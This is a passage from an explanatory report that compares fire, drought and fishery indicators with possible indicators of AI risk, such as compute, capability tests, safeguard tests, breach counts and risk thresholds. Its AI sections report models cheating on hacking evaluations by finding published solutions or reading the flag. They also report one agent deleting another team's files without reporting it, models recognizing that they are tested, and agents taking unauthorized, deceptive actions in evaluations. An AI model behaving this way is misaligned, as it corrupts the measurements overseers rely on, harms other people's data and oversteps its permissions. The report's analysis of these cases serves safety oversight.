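Because the weather terms are inside an exponential, an error in any of them changes the index by a percentage rather than a fixed number of points. If the wind on that day turned out to be 40 km/h, the index would be 86. Noble and colleagues pointed out that wind varies widely over short periods, even in one place. Many of the original records were unavailable, so they fitted their formula to the slide rule, and its precise-looking coefficients describe the slide rule's markings rather than the fires themselves.

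Adjusting the details of the index did little to improve it in the forests it was made for. *Comparing the performance of daily forest fire danger summary metrics* (Plucinski, Sullivan and McCaw, 2020) tested several ways of summarizing the index's hourly values, and several measures of soil dryness, against fire activity in six forested areas of southern Australia. The daily maximum, which agencies already used, did best, but none of the differences between summaries was statistically significant.

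### Why Australia replaced it

Australia nevertheless replaced McArthur's ratings in September 2022. *Introduction to the Australian Fire Danger Rating System* (Hollis, Matthews and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons. The old system had only two indices, for forest and for grass, which poorly represented shrubland and spinifex, a spiky desert grass. Its structure was fixed, so researchers could not add what they had since learned about how fires spread. It also lacked clear definitions of its danger classes, so nobody could properly check whether a forecast of a "very high" day had been right.

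McArthur originally designed the index to rate how hard a fire would be to put out, but agencies also came to use it to decide when to ban fires and warn the public. Most houses that burned did so on days with high ratings, but the ratings were often a poor guide to how many houses would burn. After the Black Saturday fires of 2009 killed 173 people in Victoria, fire authorities confirmed that they were using the system beyond its original design. They added a "catastrophic" category above "extreme" and moved the class boundaries, but left the basic formulas largely unchanged for another 13 years.

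The replacement uses eight models of fire behavior, each for a different type of vegetation, and calculates danger on a 1.5 km grid. Grootemaat, Matthews and colleagues (2024), in *Live trial performance of the Australian Fire Danger Rating System*, tested a prototype in the 2017–18 fire season. They compared both systems' forecasts with fire experts' judgments of how dangerous real fires had been. Their 336 observations included 72 from well-documented major fires, which they added because the season produced few extreme cases.

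| Forecast compared with expert judgment | McArthur | New prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 43% | 56% |
| Too low | 41% | 9% |
| Too high | 16% | 35% |

Much of the improvement came from replacing underestimates of the danger with overestimates, which are safer. The prototype was wrong 44% of the time, against 57% for McArthur's ratings. It rated the danger too low less than a quarter as often, but too high more than twice as often. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm an unnecessary fire ban does. The largest gain was in shrubland, where the share of correct forecasts rose from 17% to 61%. In mallee-heath, a scrubby mix of low eucalypts and shrubs, the share fell from 47% to 40%, although only 15 observations came from there.

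The experts could see the forecasts while making their judgments, which may have brought their judgments closer to the forecasts. They also disagreed with each other, giving McArthur ratings from the lowest class to the second highest for the same description of a complicated forest fire. Grootemaat and colleagues describe another problem, which affects almost any index people act on. On a dangerous day, crews wait on standby and put a fire out while it is small. Observers then record a small fire, which makes a correct warning look exaggerated.

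A second trial, in New South Wales between September 2021 and January 2022, compared the two systems on whether to declare a total fire ban, the decision that affects most people. The old system reached the level for a ban in five cases and the new one in eight, while the fire service declared six bans, according to *Lessons from NSW RFS trial of the Australian Fire Danger Rating System*. Four of the new system's eight cases were in a single district, where the service declared no bans. Fire managers thought the new system slightly overestimated the danger from spinifex and mallee there, and from several other types of vegetation after recent rain. The project team adjusted the calculations. The season was unusually wet, so the trial offered little evidence about how the system performs in the worst conditions.

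Australia's official ratings also summarize a whole district in one word. They use the 90th percentile of the district's grid squares, according to *An Explanation of Fire Weather District Ratings Calculations* from AFAC, the national council of fire agencies. This keeps one unusually high reading from raising the rating for the whole district, but up to a tenth of the district can be more dangerous than the rating suggests.

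### From fire behavior to burned houses

Even a perfect forecast of fire behavior would not fully predict harm, because harm also depends on what is in the fire's path, such as houses. The next phase of the Australian system therefore adds indices for ignition, suppression and impact. For the impact index, Krix, Monks and colleagues (2025), in *Developing an impact index for the Australian Fire Danger Rating System*, compared 10,865 buildings destroyed by wildfires with 11,971 that survived. Their model uses the number of buildings around each one, the amount of cleared land, the height of the trees and the ruggedness of the ground. It correctly identified 67% of the destroyed buildings and 69% of the survivors. The two groups were hard to tell apart because every survivor stood within 250 meters of a destroyed building.

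Climate change may also affect how well the indices work. Kessenich, Bukovsky and colleagues, in *Multiple Fire Index Examination of Future Climate Change Affecting Wildfire Seasonality*, calculated eight US and Canadian fire indices from 13 simulations of the future climate, assuming high emissions. By the end of the century, most of the contiguous United States had significantly more days above the danger thresholds, but for mid-century the indices gave conflicting results in some regions on whether dangerous days would become more or less common. The indices respond differently to heat, humidity and rain, so two that give similar results now can diverge as the climate changes. When that happens, at least one has become a worse measure of fire danger, and managers won't know which until they have years of new fires to compare them with.

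### Drought indices and the baseline problem

A water supplier can measure its reservoir directly, but to compare dryness between places, or to notice a drought before the reservoir drops, agencies mostly use indices based on percentiles. *The Relationship of Drought Frequency and Duration to Time Scales* (McKee, Doesken and Kleist, 1993) introduced one of the most common, the Standardized Precipitation Index. An analyst adds up the rain at a station over, say, the last three months and compares the total with the same three months in every other year on record. A fitted curve then converts the total into standard deviations from normal. A value of −1 means the period was drier than in about 84% of years, and −2 means it was drier than in about 98%.

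The drought index puts Arizona and Oregon on the same scale, but it measures how rare the dryness is, not how much damage it does. A record dry spring does little damage in a city whose reservoirs are full. The reading also depends on the period it covers. After one wet month in the middle of a two-year drought, the one-month index can be positive while the 24-month index remains deeply negative. Both are correct, but the one-month index is better for judging a farmer's topsoil and the 24-month index for judging an aquifer.

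The US Drought Monitor deals with this by having a person weigh the evidence. The National Drought Mitigation Center at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln and two federal departments have produced the map since 1999. Its five classes correspond to percentiles: abnormally dry (21st to 30th), moderate drought (11th to 20th), severe (6th to 10th), extreme (3rd to 5th) and exceptional (2nd or below). Each week one author from a rotating group compares rainfall indices, soil moisture, streamflow and other measurements, then sends drafts to hundreds of local experts, who may report local conditions such as failing wells or healthy hay. The author uses data up to Tuesday morning and publishes the map on Thursday.

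An experienced drought map author can ignore readings from a broken rain gauge that a formula would still use. But nobody can rerun an author's judgment on old data to see how often it would have been right. Local experts may also want the map to show more severe drought, since some farm payments depend on it.

The underlying indices can disagree a great deal. A Standardized Precipitation Index of −1.7 counts as "severe" on McKee's original scale and "extreme" on the Drought Monitor's. Indices disagreed more seriously about California's 2012–2014 drought. In the summer of 2014, the Drought Monitor placed 58% of the state in its worst class. *How Unusual Is the 2012–2014 California Drought?* (Griffin and Anchukaitis, 2014) compared those years with tree-ring records and found that precipitation was very low but within the natural range, while a soil moisture index that also accounted for heat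 showed the worst drought in about 1,200 years. The paper estimated that high temperatures had made the 2014 drought roughly 36% more severe. An agency's judgment of how unusual the drought was would therefore have depended on which index it used.

Percentiles also depend on the period used for comparison. In *Drought Assessment Has Been Outpaced by Climate Change*, Hoylman, Bocinsky and Jencso (2022) examined records from 1,934 US weather stations and found that comparing today's weather with 60 or more years of records can substantially distort measures of a drought's severity, because the early decades no longer reflect what is likely. If average rainfall fell by half a standard deviation, conditions that used to occur in one year out of 20 would occur in about one year out of eight, and "extreme" drought would become fairly common.

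Hoylman and colleagues favor a shorter baseline of about 30 years where the climate is changing quickly. The shorter baseline restores the meaning of the percentiles, but it can also remove a drought from the map while the reservoir stays just as low. The recent baseline is probably better for a farmer who has switched to hardier crops, but the old one better reflects the harm to a city whose dam was built for 1950s rainfall.

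### How scientists estimate a fish stock

Scientists can't count the fish in the sea, so they estimate their numbers from catches. Growth rings in a fish's ear bones show its age. Biologists can sample landings to estimate how many fish born in a particular year were caught at each age, then work backward to reconstruct how many were alive.

Suppose 50 million cod born in the same year are alive when they turn six, and boats caught another 20 million from the same group during the previous year. Scientists often assume a natural death rate of 0.2 per year, which would kill about 18% of the fish in a year without fishing. If the whole catch is treated as taken mid-year, the number alive when they turned five was 50·e<sup>0.2</sup> + 20·e<sup>0.1</sup>, or about 83 million. Repeating the calculation for each younger age gives the group's size at each of those ages.

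The calculation starts from the number of fish alive now. Boats haven't caught those fish yet, so scientists have to estimate the number from other evidence. A research ship can tow the same net in a planned pattern of places every year, or analysts can use the commercial catch rate, which is the tonnes of fish that boats bring in per hour of fishing. Estimates for years long past become quite reliable, but the estimate for this year, which the next quota depends on, is the least certain.

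Commercial catch rates are cheap to collect and arrive quickly, but they tend to fall more slowly than the stock because captains go where the fish are instead of fishing in random places. *Is Catch-per-Unit-Effort Proportional to Abundance?* (Harley, Myers and Dunn, 2001) compared catch rates with independent surveys for many stocks. It modeled the catch rate as proportional to stock size raised to a power, which was typically between 0.64 and 0.75. With a power of 0.7, catch rates fall by only 38% when the stock halves, and by 80% when it loses 90% of its fish.

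### Northern cod

In 1977, Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles off Newfoundland and expected the northern cod, which foreign fleets had heavily overfished, to recover. Government scientists relied partly on research surveys, which were noisy from year to year, and partly on the catch rates of offshore trawlers. Those catch rates rose for much of the 1980s, and the assessments showed a growing stock.

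The trawler crews were getting better at finding cod as their electronics improved and they learned where the fish gathered. Rose and Kulka (1999), in *Hyperaggregation of Fish and Fisheries*, describe how the remaining cod also concentrated in a smaller area as the stock declined, so a trawler working there could fill its nets faster than before. Inshore fishermen, who set fixed traps near the coast and waited for the cod to arrive, complained of poor catches from the middle of the decade. Their catches were arguably a better measure of the stock than the trawlers' catches.

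By 1989 scientists had concluded that boats had been taking roughly twice the intended share of the cod stock each year. In July 1992 the government closed the fishery, which put about 30,000 people out of work. The catch rate was quick to obtain, but it had stopped tracking the number of cod.

### The sardine rule and the temperature at the pier

Managers of the Pacific sardine wanted to know how productive the stock would be as well as how large it was. Jacobson and MacCall (1995), in *Stock-Recruitment Models for Pacific Sardine*, found that more young sardines survived when the sea was warm. The Pacific Fishery Management Council, which oversees the US West Coast fishery, therefore put temperature into its harvest control rule. The rule used a three-year average of water temperature at the Scripps pier in La Jolla, California, where daily records go back to 1916. Boats could take 5% of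 the stock above a protected reserve in cool conditions and up to 15% in warm ones. The share rose from the lower limit to the upper one over less than half a degree Celsius, so a small error in the relationship between temperature and survival could triple the permitted catch.

*Re-assessment of the Stock–Recruit and Temperature–Recruit Relationships for Pacific Sardine* (McClatchie, Goericke and colleagues, 2010) repeated the analysis with more recent years and found that the pier temperature no longer predicted the number of young fish. The council dropped the temperature term from its calculation of the overfishing limit and used a constant rate. *Temperature Dependence of Pacific Sardine Recruitment in the California Current Ecosystem Revisited and Revised* (Lindegren and Checkley, 2013) found the link again using temperatures from research cruises offshore, where the sardines spawn.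 In 2014 the council adopted a new temperature term based on the offshore measurements.

The council seems to have followed the evidence at each step, but an exceptional marine heat wave soon tested the new term. The northeast Pacific was unusually warm from 2014 to 2016, which should have been good for sardines, yet the stock stayed small. The main US fishery closed in 2015 and was still closed a decade later. A depleted stock has few adults to produce young fish, so this one failure doesn't disprove the relationship, but it shows that a correlation offers little protection when something else is limiting the stock.

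### Why the readings gave no warning

Each of these measures worked under the conditions in which people first tested it. McArthur's index described fires in the forests he had studied, and trawler catch rates reflected the number of cod while the cod were spread out. Then agencies applied the index to shrubland, the rainfall shifted, the cod bunched together, and the number of young sardines stopped tracking the temperature at the pier. The instruments still worked, and their readings looked as plausible as before. People discovered the problem only when they compared the measures with separate evidence of the harm, such as a research survey or records of real fires, and for northern cod they made that comparison too late.

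## What could serve as an indicator of AI risk

Possible indicators of AI risk are either model-level or ambient. Model-level indicators measure one AI model, for example its score on a hacking test. Ambient indicators measure conditions outside any one model, such as the number of data breaches that companies report in a month. Model-level results are usually available before the public can use the model, which is early enough to act, but a high score on a hacking test may never lead to harm. Counts of data breaches measure actual harm, but only after it has happened.

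### Training compute

A developer calculates training compute by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, and then by six. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the parameters afterwards. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, nearly four times the EU's threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> for xAI's Grok 4, released a year later.

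Developers know how much compute they used to train a model, and the scale has no upper limit. But the capability that a given amount of compute indicates changes over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, 10<sup>25</sup> operations achieve what took 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> two years earlier, and a threshold that nobody updates lets through steadily more capable models. Drought percentiles with an outdated baseline have the same problem. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls compute a very imperfect proxy for risk and recommends it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve closer testing.

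### Tests of dangerous capabilities

In a dangerous-capability test, evaluators give the model tasks that an attacker would need to carry out, then record the share it completes. In a typical hacking test, the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag.

Cheating can inflate these scores. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. Under the ordinary instructions, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but in more than a third of those passes the model had cheated, for example by searching the internet for a published solution. Excluding those passes lowered the average to 26.1% and showed that some models' scores had been up to five times too high. Earlier audits of Cybench, a widely used test of this kind, found far less cheating, with 0.3% of all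 logs affected in one audit and 3.4% of successful attempts in another.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute checked for cheating on cyber tasks did cheat. Cheating can make a score too high, but for a safety rule that is a better mistake than a score that is too low, as it was for Australia's new fire ratings. Some of the cheating also took skill, since a model that reads the flag from the computers running the test has shown some ability to get at files it shouldn't, even though it hasn't solved the task. Clumsy prompting or a model's refusal to try can make a score too low, which could lead a company to release a dangerous model without safeguards. A score may also be unreliable because the model recognizes that it is being tested.

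The tests also quickly become too easy. Researchers published Cybench in August 2024, and by February 2026 Anthropic described it as "saturated", with its newest model passing nearly every task. On December 1, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organizations to reassess their risk because two models had solved the hardest hacking test that the AI Security Institute had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A saturated test can still show that a model is above a rule's entry level, if that level is within the test's range, but a company can't use it to determine how far above the level the model is or whether the next model is more dangerous.

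### Composite scores and task length

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids part of this problem by combining dozens of benchmarks. It assumes that each model has a capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is then

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Epoch AI's capabilities index estimates each model's capability, each benchmark's difficulty and how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. It uses the values that best fit all the published results together. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because many models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the index can compare an old model with a new one even if they share no benchmark. When one benchmark saturates, Epoch AI can add a harder one. Epoch AI fixed the arbitrary scale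 by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Gemini 3 Pro reached about 154 in November 2025.

The index suits a proposal like the one by Lifland and colleagues, in which the government monitors the overall pace of progress. It is a poor trigger for restrictions aimed at a specific danger, because a model could gain several points by getting better at mathematics without knowing any more about pathogens.

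METR measures how long a task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has the model attempt the same ones, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour at 50% but only 15 minutes at 80%.

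Hours are easier to interpret than index points, but the estimates have become very uncertain as models have become too capable for the tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Its first estimate for the next version, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. An entry level of 10 hours would have fallen inside both intervals, so METR could not have said with confidence whether either model had reached it.

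### How well safeguards hold, and how often models misbehave

Unlike capability scores, measurements of a model's safeguards and behavior can improve as its developer works on them. The security company Gray Swan began publishing both kinds in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 78 model releases and 17 benchmarks, and the company keeps the test questions private so that they don't end up in training data.

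Gray Swan tests chemical and biological safeguards by trying to trick a model into helping with a weapon, then estimates the chance that one attempt succeeds. On the chemical test, the estimate was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Attackers can try repeatedly, and if every attempt had the same independent chance, they would have about even odds of succeeding at least once after 12 attempts on Gemini 4 Neon and 50 on GPT-6.2 Astra. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from failure and companies close suspicious accounts. A rule would therefore need to specify how many attempts it allows for and how quickly the company must notice them.

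Gray Swan's misbehavior test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary work. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and the testers run each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of files, deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and did not report it. Across the 20 models, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

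The range is too wide to be noise, but differences between the lowest scores are less reliable. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, about the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%). A model that cheated occasionally in every scenario could get the same score but would need a different remedy. The best models already score close to zero, so the test will soon be unable to measure further improvement.

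It is less certain whether this cheating predicts anything worse. Cawley (2026) is headlined *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, and there is some evidence for that connection. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Anthropic found in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously in other ways. This supports using the cheating rate as a warning sign, but it doesn't establish that a model with a 4% rate is five times as dangerous as one with a 0.8% rate.

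### The attack figures of autumn 2026

The most informative ambient series from 2026 comes from Japan, where companies must report certain leaks of personal data to the government. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) gives the number of these reports that involved unauthorized access.

| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Leaks affecting over 1 million people | Leaks of unknown size |
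|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 | 5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 | 11 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 | 15 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 | 57 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 | 22 | 197 |

The daily rate of reports in early October was about nine times the spring average. The entire previous fiscal year had only 1,256 reports, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). Reports had also risen every month since May, so an official tracking them would have had some warning before the jump.

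Part of the jump may come from how Japan counts, because when a company hires a contractor to handle its data, both may report the same attack. On November 13, an attack on one service provider, Plaid, led to breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each had filed a report, that attack would have produced more reports than were filed in all of fiscal 2025. The figures are also preliminary and exclude banks and telecommunications companies, which report to other authorities.

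Publicity can also increase the number of reported leaks. On October 7, in the middle of the 16 days, the commission issued a public warning about large leaks, *「大規模な漏えい等事案を踏まえた対応について（注意喚起）」の公表* (2026). Such a warning could prompt companies to check their systems and report breaches they would otherwise have missed or kept quiet. But publicity alone would probably have brought in mostly small cases. Leaks affecting more than a million people rose from seven in April to June to 22 in the 16 days, so some of the increase was almost certainly real.

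Other counts also show incidents rising, but their totals differ. Haberler's *Japon şirketlerinde yapay zekayla veri ihlalleri arttı, ekimde 193 vaka bildirildi* (2026) gives 193 incidents for the whole of October, up 138% from September. A survey by the MM Research Institute found 237 in November. A rule has to specify the counting method as well as the entry level, because an entry level of 500 a month would have restricted AI in October under the regulator's count but never under either of the others.

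None of these series measures AI's share of the attacks. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on the Japanese breaches, describes many of them as powered by AI tools. But ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026) reports that Japan's National Cybersecurity Office called the use of AI only a possibility. Investigators often can't tell whether AI was used, because an AI agent that logs in with a stolen password leaves much the same traces as a person who does.

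The British case shows how late an ambient reading can be. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), published on September 22, reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported the same on November 3. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency therefore took about two months to recognize the rise, and it gave no figure that a rule could use.

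The NCSC also observed that the attackers' current tools are easy to detect, which may change if developers design later tools for stealth. The number of detected attacks could then fall while the number of successful ones rose. Canadian scientists misjudged northern cod in a similar way when they relied on trawler catch rates.

### Incident reports and time to patch

A broader ambient indicator is the number of reported AI incidents of any kind. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that includes alleged harms, recorded 233 incidents for 2024, 56% more than the year before, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Many entries come from news reports, so the total rises when journalists take more interest in AI. It also rises as more people use AI, even if each use becomes safer. A rate per million users would be more informative, but companies don't publish usage figures consistently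 enough to calculate it well.

Mandatory reporting should produce better data, but *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that the current legal definitions would miss many incidents. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. The EU's definition of a serious incident also mostly requires actual harm. A developer can see that someone has stolen its model, but usually not what the thief does with it, so an indicator built on these reports could stay at zero after a very dangerous theft.

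The laws also apply to incidents one at a time. At its peak, the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 sexualized images of people per hour without their consent. No single image comes near SB 53's thresholds, but together they did serious harm. Gomez and colleagues recommend copying banks, which always expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. For an ongoing harm, the indicator would be an abnormal change in its rate. This is the most promising of the ambient designs because the rate can return to normal, which would give the rule an exit level. The design depends on companies agreeing on what to count. OpenAI publishes the share of users who show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic measures how often conversations could "disempower" the user, so their figures can't be combined.

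Time to patch, the number of days between the release of a software fix and its installation, measures defenses rather than attacks. It matters because attackers study fixes to learn where the flaws were. Verizon's 2024 breach report found that organizations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Google's security company Mandiant found that attackers first exploited flaws disclosed in 2023 after an average of five days, down from 32 for the previous two years. The gap between the two figures is arguably a better indicator than either, because it estimates how long systems stay exposed. A count of patches would be much harder to interpret. The Linux project fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month of 2026, which could mean that its software was becoming more dangerous or that AI was helping defenders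 make it safer.

The table applies the three validity tests to each candidate.

| Indicator | Does it track harm? | Does it hold up as conditions change? | Is it early enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Weakly | No, training becomes more efficient | Yes, before training |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Fairly well for the ability tested | Only until models reach the top score | Yes, before release |
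| Capabilities Index | Weakly, as it measures general ability | Yes, if Epoch AI keeps adding harder benchmarks | Around release |
| Time horizon | Weakly | Only while METR has long enough tasks | Around release |
| Safeguard tests | Fairly well for misuse of a company's own service | No, attackers invent new methods | Yes, before release |
| Misbehavior rates | Plausibly, on limited evidence | Uncertain | Before or soon after release |
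| Breach and attack counts | Yes, but AI's share is unknown | Publicity and stealth both distort them | Weeks late |
| AI incident reports | Partly, as they miss gradual harms | News coverage and wider use distort them | Late |
| Time to patch | Indirectly | Probably | Yes, for later attacks |

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

All of these are substitutes for what people actually care about, the chance of serious harm. A risk threshold sets a limit on that chance directly. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold for AI might forbid a model from raising the likelihood that criminals do a given amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Other industries already have such limits. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK, a nuclear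 plant may not expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000, and regulators regard a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

A capability threshold depends on someone having already judged that a certain ability makes the risk too high. A risk threshold makes that judgment explicit. It also lets a company choose the cheapest safeguards that keep risk under the limit, and makes it harder to decide after seeing the results that the risk was acceptable.

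The drawback is that the estimates are very uncertain. If 20 people a year try to make a biological weapon and a new model raises each one's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, the chance of at least one success in a year rises from 2% to 18%. But nobody knows how many people try. With the new model, the chance would be 2% if two people tried and 87% if 200 did. A company that wanted to release its model could assume a low number and defend it in good faith.

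Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend a compromise in which companies set a risk threshold, work out which capabilities would push the estimated risk above it and which safeguards would bring the risk back down, and then base decisions mainly on the resulting capability thresholds. US nuclear regulators use risk limits in a similar way to decide which safety measures are adequate. The compromise is sensible, but any uncertainty in the risk estimate carries over to the capability thresholds derived from it.

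Experts seem to prefer capability and risk thresholds to compute thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) drew responses from 166 of 379 invited experts in the autumn of 2024. Most invitations went to the OECD's network of AI policy experts and the rest to AI researchers. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They favored having capability thresholds (1.13) and risk thresholds (1.07) but only weakly supported compute thresholds (0.28), a question that divided them more than any other. They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), and rejected letting AI companies set them alone (−1.43).

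Respondents averaged 0.00 on whether a model that exceeds a risk threshold should automatically be barred from deployment. They did want companies to pause if a model passed a capability threshold and the companies could not provide adequate safeguards (0.83). They worried that companies would play down risks to stay under a limit (1.44) and that reliable methods for estimating risk don't exist (1.23). Private-sector respondents were less concerned than others about the weaknesses of capability tests (0.67 against 1.46).

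Schuett also co-wrote the paper on risk thresholds, and the survey uses that paper's categories. The survey had no direct question about whether thresholds suit AI, so people who doubt the whole approach had little chance to say so. The answers also predate nearly all the events and readings of 2026. They are good evidence of what informed people wanted from a threshold, but not of whether one would work.

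### Harms without a record

Jolly and colleagues could check the US fire index against fire records because forests burn every year. Nobody can do this for an AI-assisted pandemic or a loss of control over AI systems, because neither has happened. Four years without a catastrophe are also very weak evidence of safety. Even if the annual risk were constant at about 53%, there would be a 5% chance of four years without a catastrophe, so the record can't rule out a risk that high at the usual 95% confidence level. The risk also isn't constant, because each year's models are more capable than the last.

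This objection is serious, and it is strongest for the harms that most of the companies' thresholds cover. It is much weaker for cyberattacks, where Japan alone recorded hundreds of breaches in a month. An agency could check an index of cyber risk against those records within a year or two if it could identify which attacks involved AI.

One approach is to study precursors, smaller events that could lead to the harm. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this since 1979. When something goes wrong at a reactor, its analysts estimate the probability that the event would have led to core damage. They classify the event as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole deep into the lid of the reactor vessel, and the analysts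 estimated the probability at about 6 in 1,000. The method produces regular risk estimates for an accident that almost never happens. It works because engineers know how a reactor is built and which valves and pumps would have to fail next. The steps that would lead to an AI disaster are not understood in this way, so an analyst could list precursors but could not say how likely each one is to end in disaster.

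Near misses could also serve as an indicator. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly through basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that agents running on the two companies' models took unauthorized actions online in a British evaluation. These cases show that some safeguards fail in practice, but turning them into a rate is harder. Aviation investigates near misses without assigning blame, which encourages people to report them, but an AI company has much more to lose from an honest report. People also disagree about which cases count. When Gomez and colleagues tried their own reporting criteria on ten incidents, they escalated five, issued a lesser alert for two and discarded three,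 including an alleged ricin plot that they had themselves labeled a near miss.

That leaves structured expert judgment. In one established method, experts first answer questions whose answers the organizers already know, and those who do well get more weight on the questions that matter. For AI, the largest effort of this general kind is the tournament reported in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023), in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions, debated for months. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

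Early results slightly favor the specialists. They gave an AI system an 8.6% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025. But both groups had thought it very unlikely, and a better forecast about a mathematics contest is weak evidence of good judgment about extinction. A government that set its limit for extinction risk at 1% would restrict AI only if it trusted the specialists over the superforecasters.

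## Turning a reading into a restriction

A high ERC restricts campfires only if a rule ties a limit to it. Some rules use steps, so the limit stays the same until the indicator reaches a set level and then changes all at once. Others use a slope, so every change in the reading moves the limit a little. Fire and drought managers mostly use steps, and fisheries managers mostly use slopes.

### Idaho's two steps

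Idaho's 2025 fire restrictions plan, which Rob Haddock applied in the Sawtooth forest, has two steps, called Stage I and Stage II. Agencies across the state share it, and a 2026 edition has since replaced it. According to the Idaho Department of Lands' *Fire Restrictions Finder*, restrictions are a last resort and cover all land in the designated area, whoever owns it. But the Bureau of Land Management says the 2025 order covered all land in the area north of U.S. Route 20 and only national forest land south of it.

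The plan lists six criteria, two of which are exact numbers. The first is a 1,000-hour fuel moisture of 12% or less. This measures moisture in the thickest dead logs, which take about 1,000 hours, or six weeks, to move most of the way toward balance with the surrounding air. The second is a three-day mean ERC at the 90th percentile. In a local record of 20 fire seasons of 120 days each, the ERC was above that level on 240 of the 2,400 days, an average of 12 days a season. Those days cluster, so a wet summer may have none and a dry one may have 40.

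Using a three-day mean keeps one hot afternoon from deciding whether the criterion is met. If the 90th percentile is an ERC of 80, readings of 84, 79 and 80 meet the criterion because they average 81, but readings of 84, 74 and 73 do not because they average 77.

Managers also look at the fire danger class, the word from "low" to "extreme" on roadside signs. Local staff may adjust the class they post for the public, for example to encourage caution before a busy weekend. Under the plan, managers are to use the "actual, not adjusted" class. This is sensible because an official who raised the posted class out of worry could otherwise cite it as evidence for a ban. Managers still have plenty of room for judgment elsewhere.

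The plan also calls for 96 hours' notice before restrictions take effect, which gives agencies time to sign orders, put up signs and warn logging crews. With the three-day mean, this means a ban may start a week after the land first dries past the threshold. The moisture in large logs barely changes in a week, so the delay does little harm, but it would be too long for a rule based on wind speed, which can change within hours.

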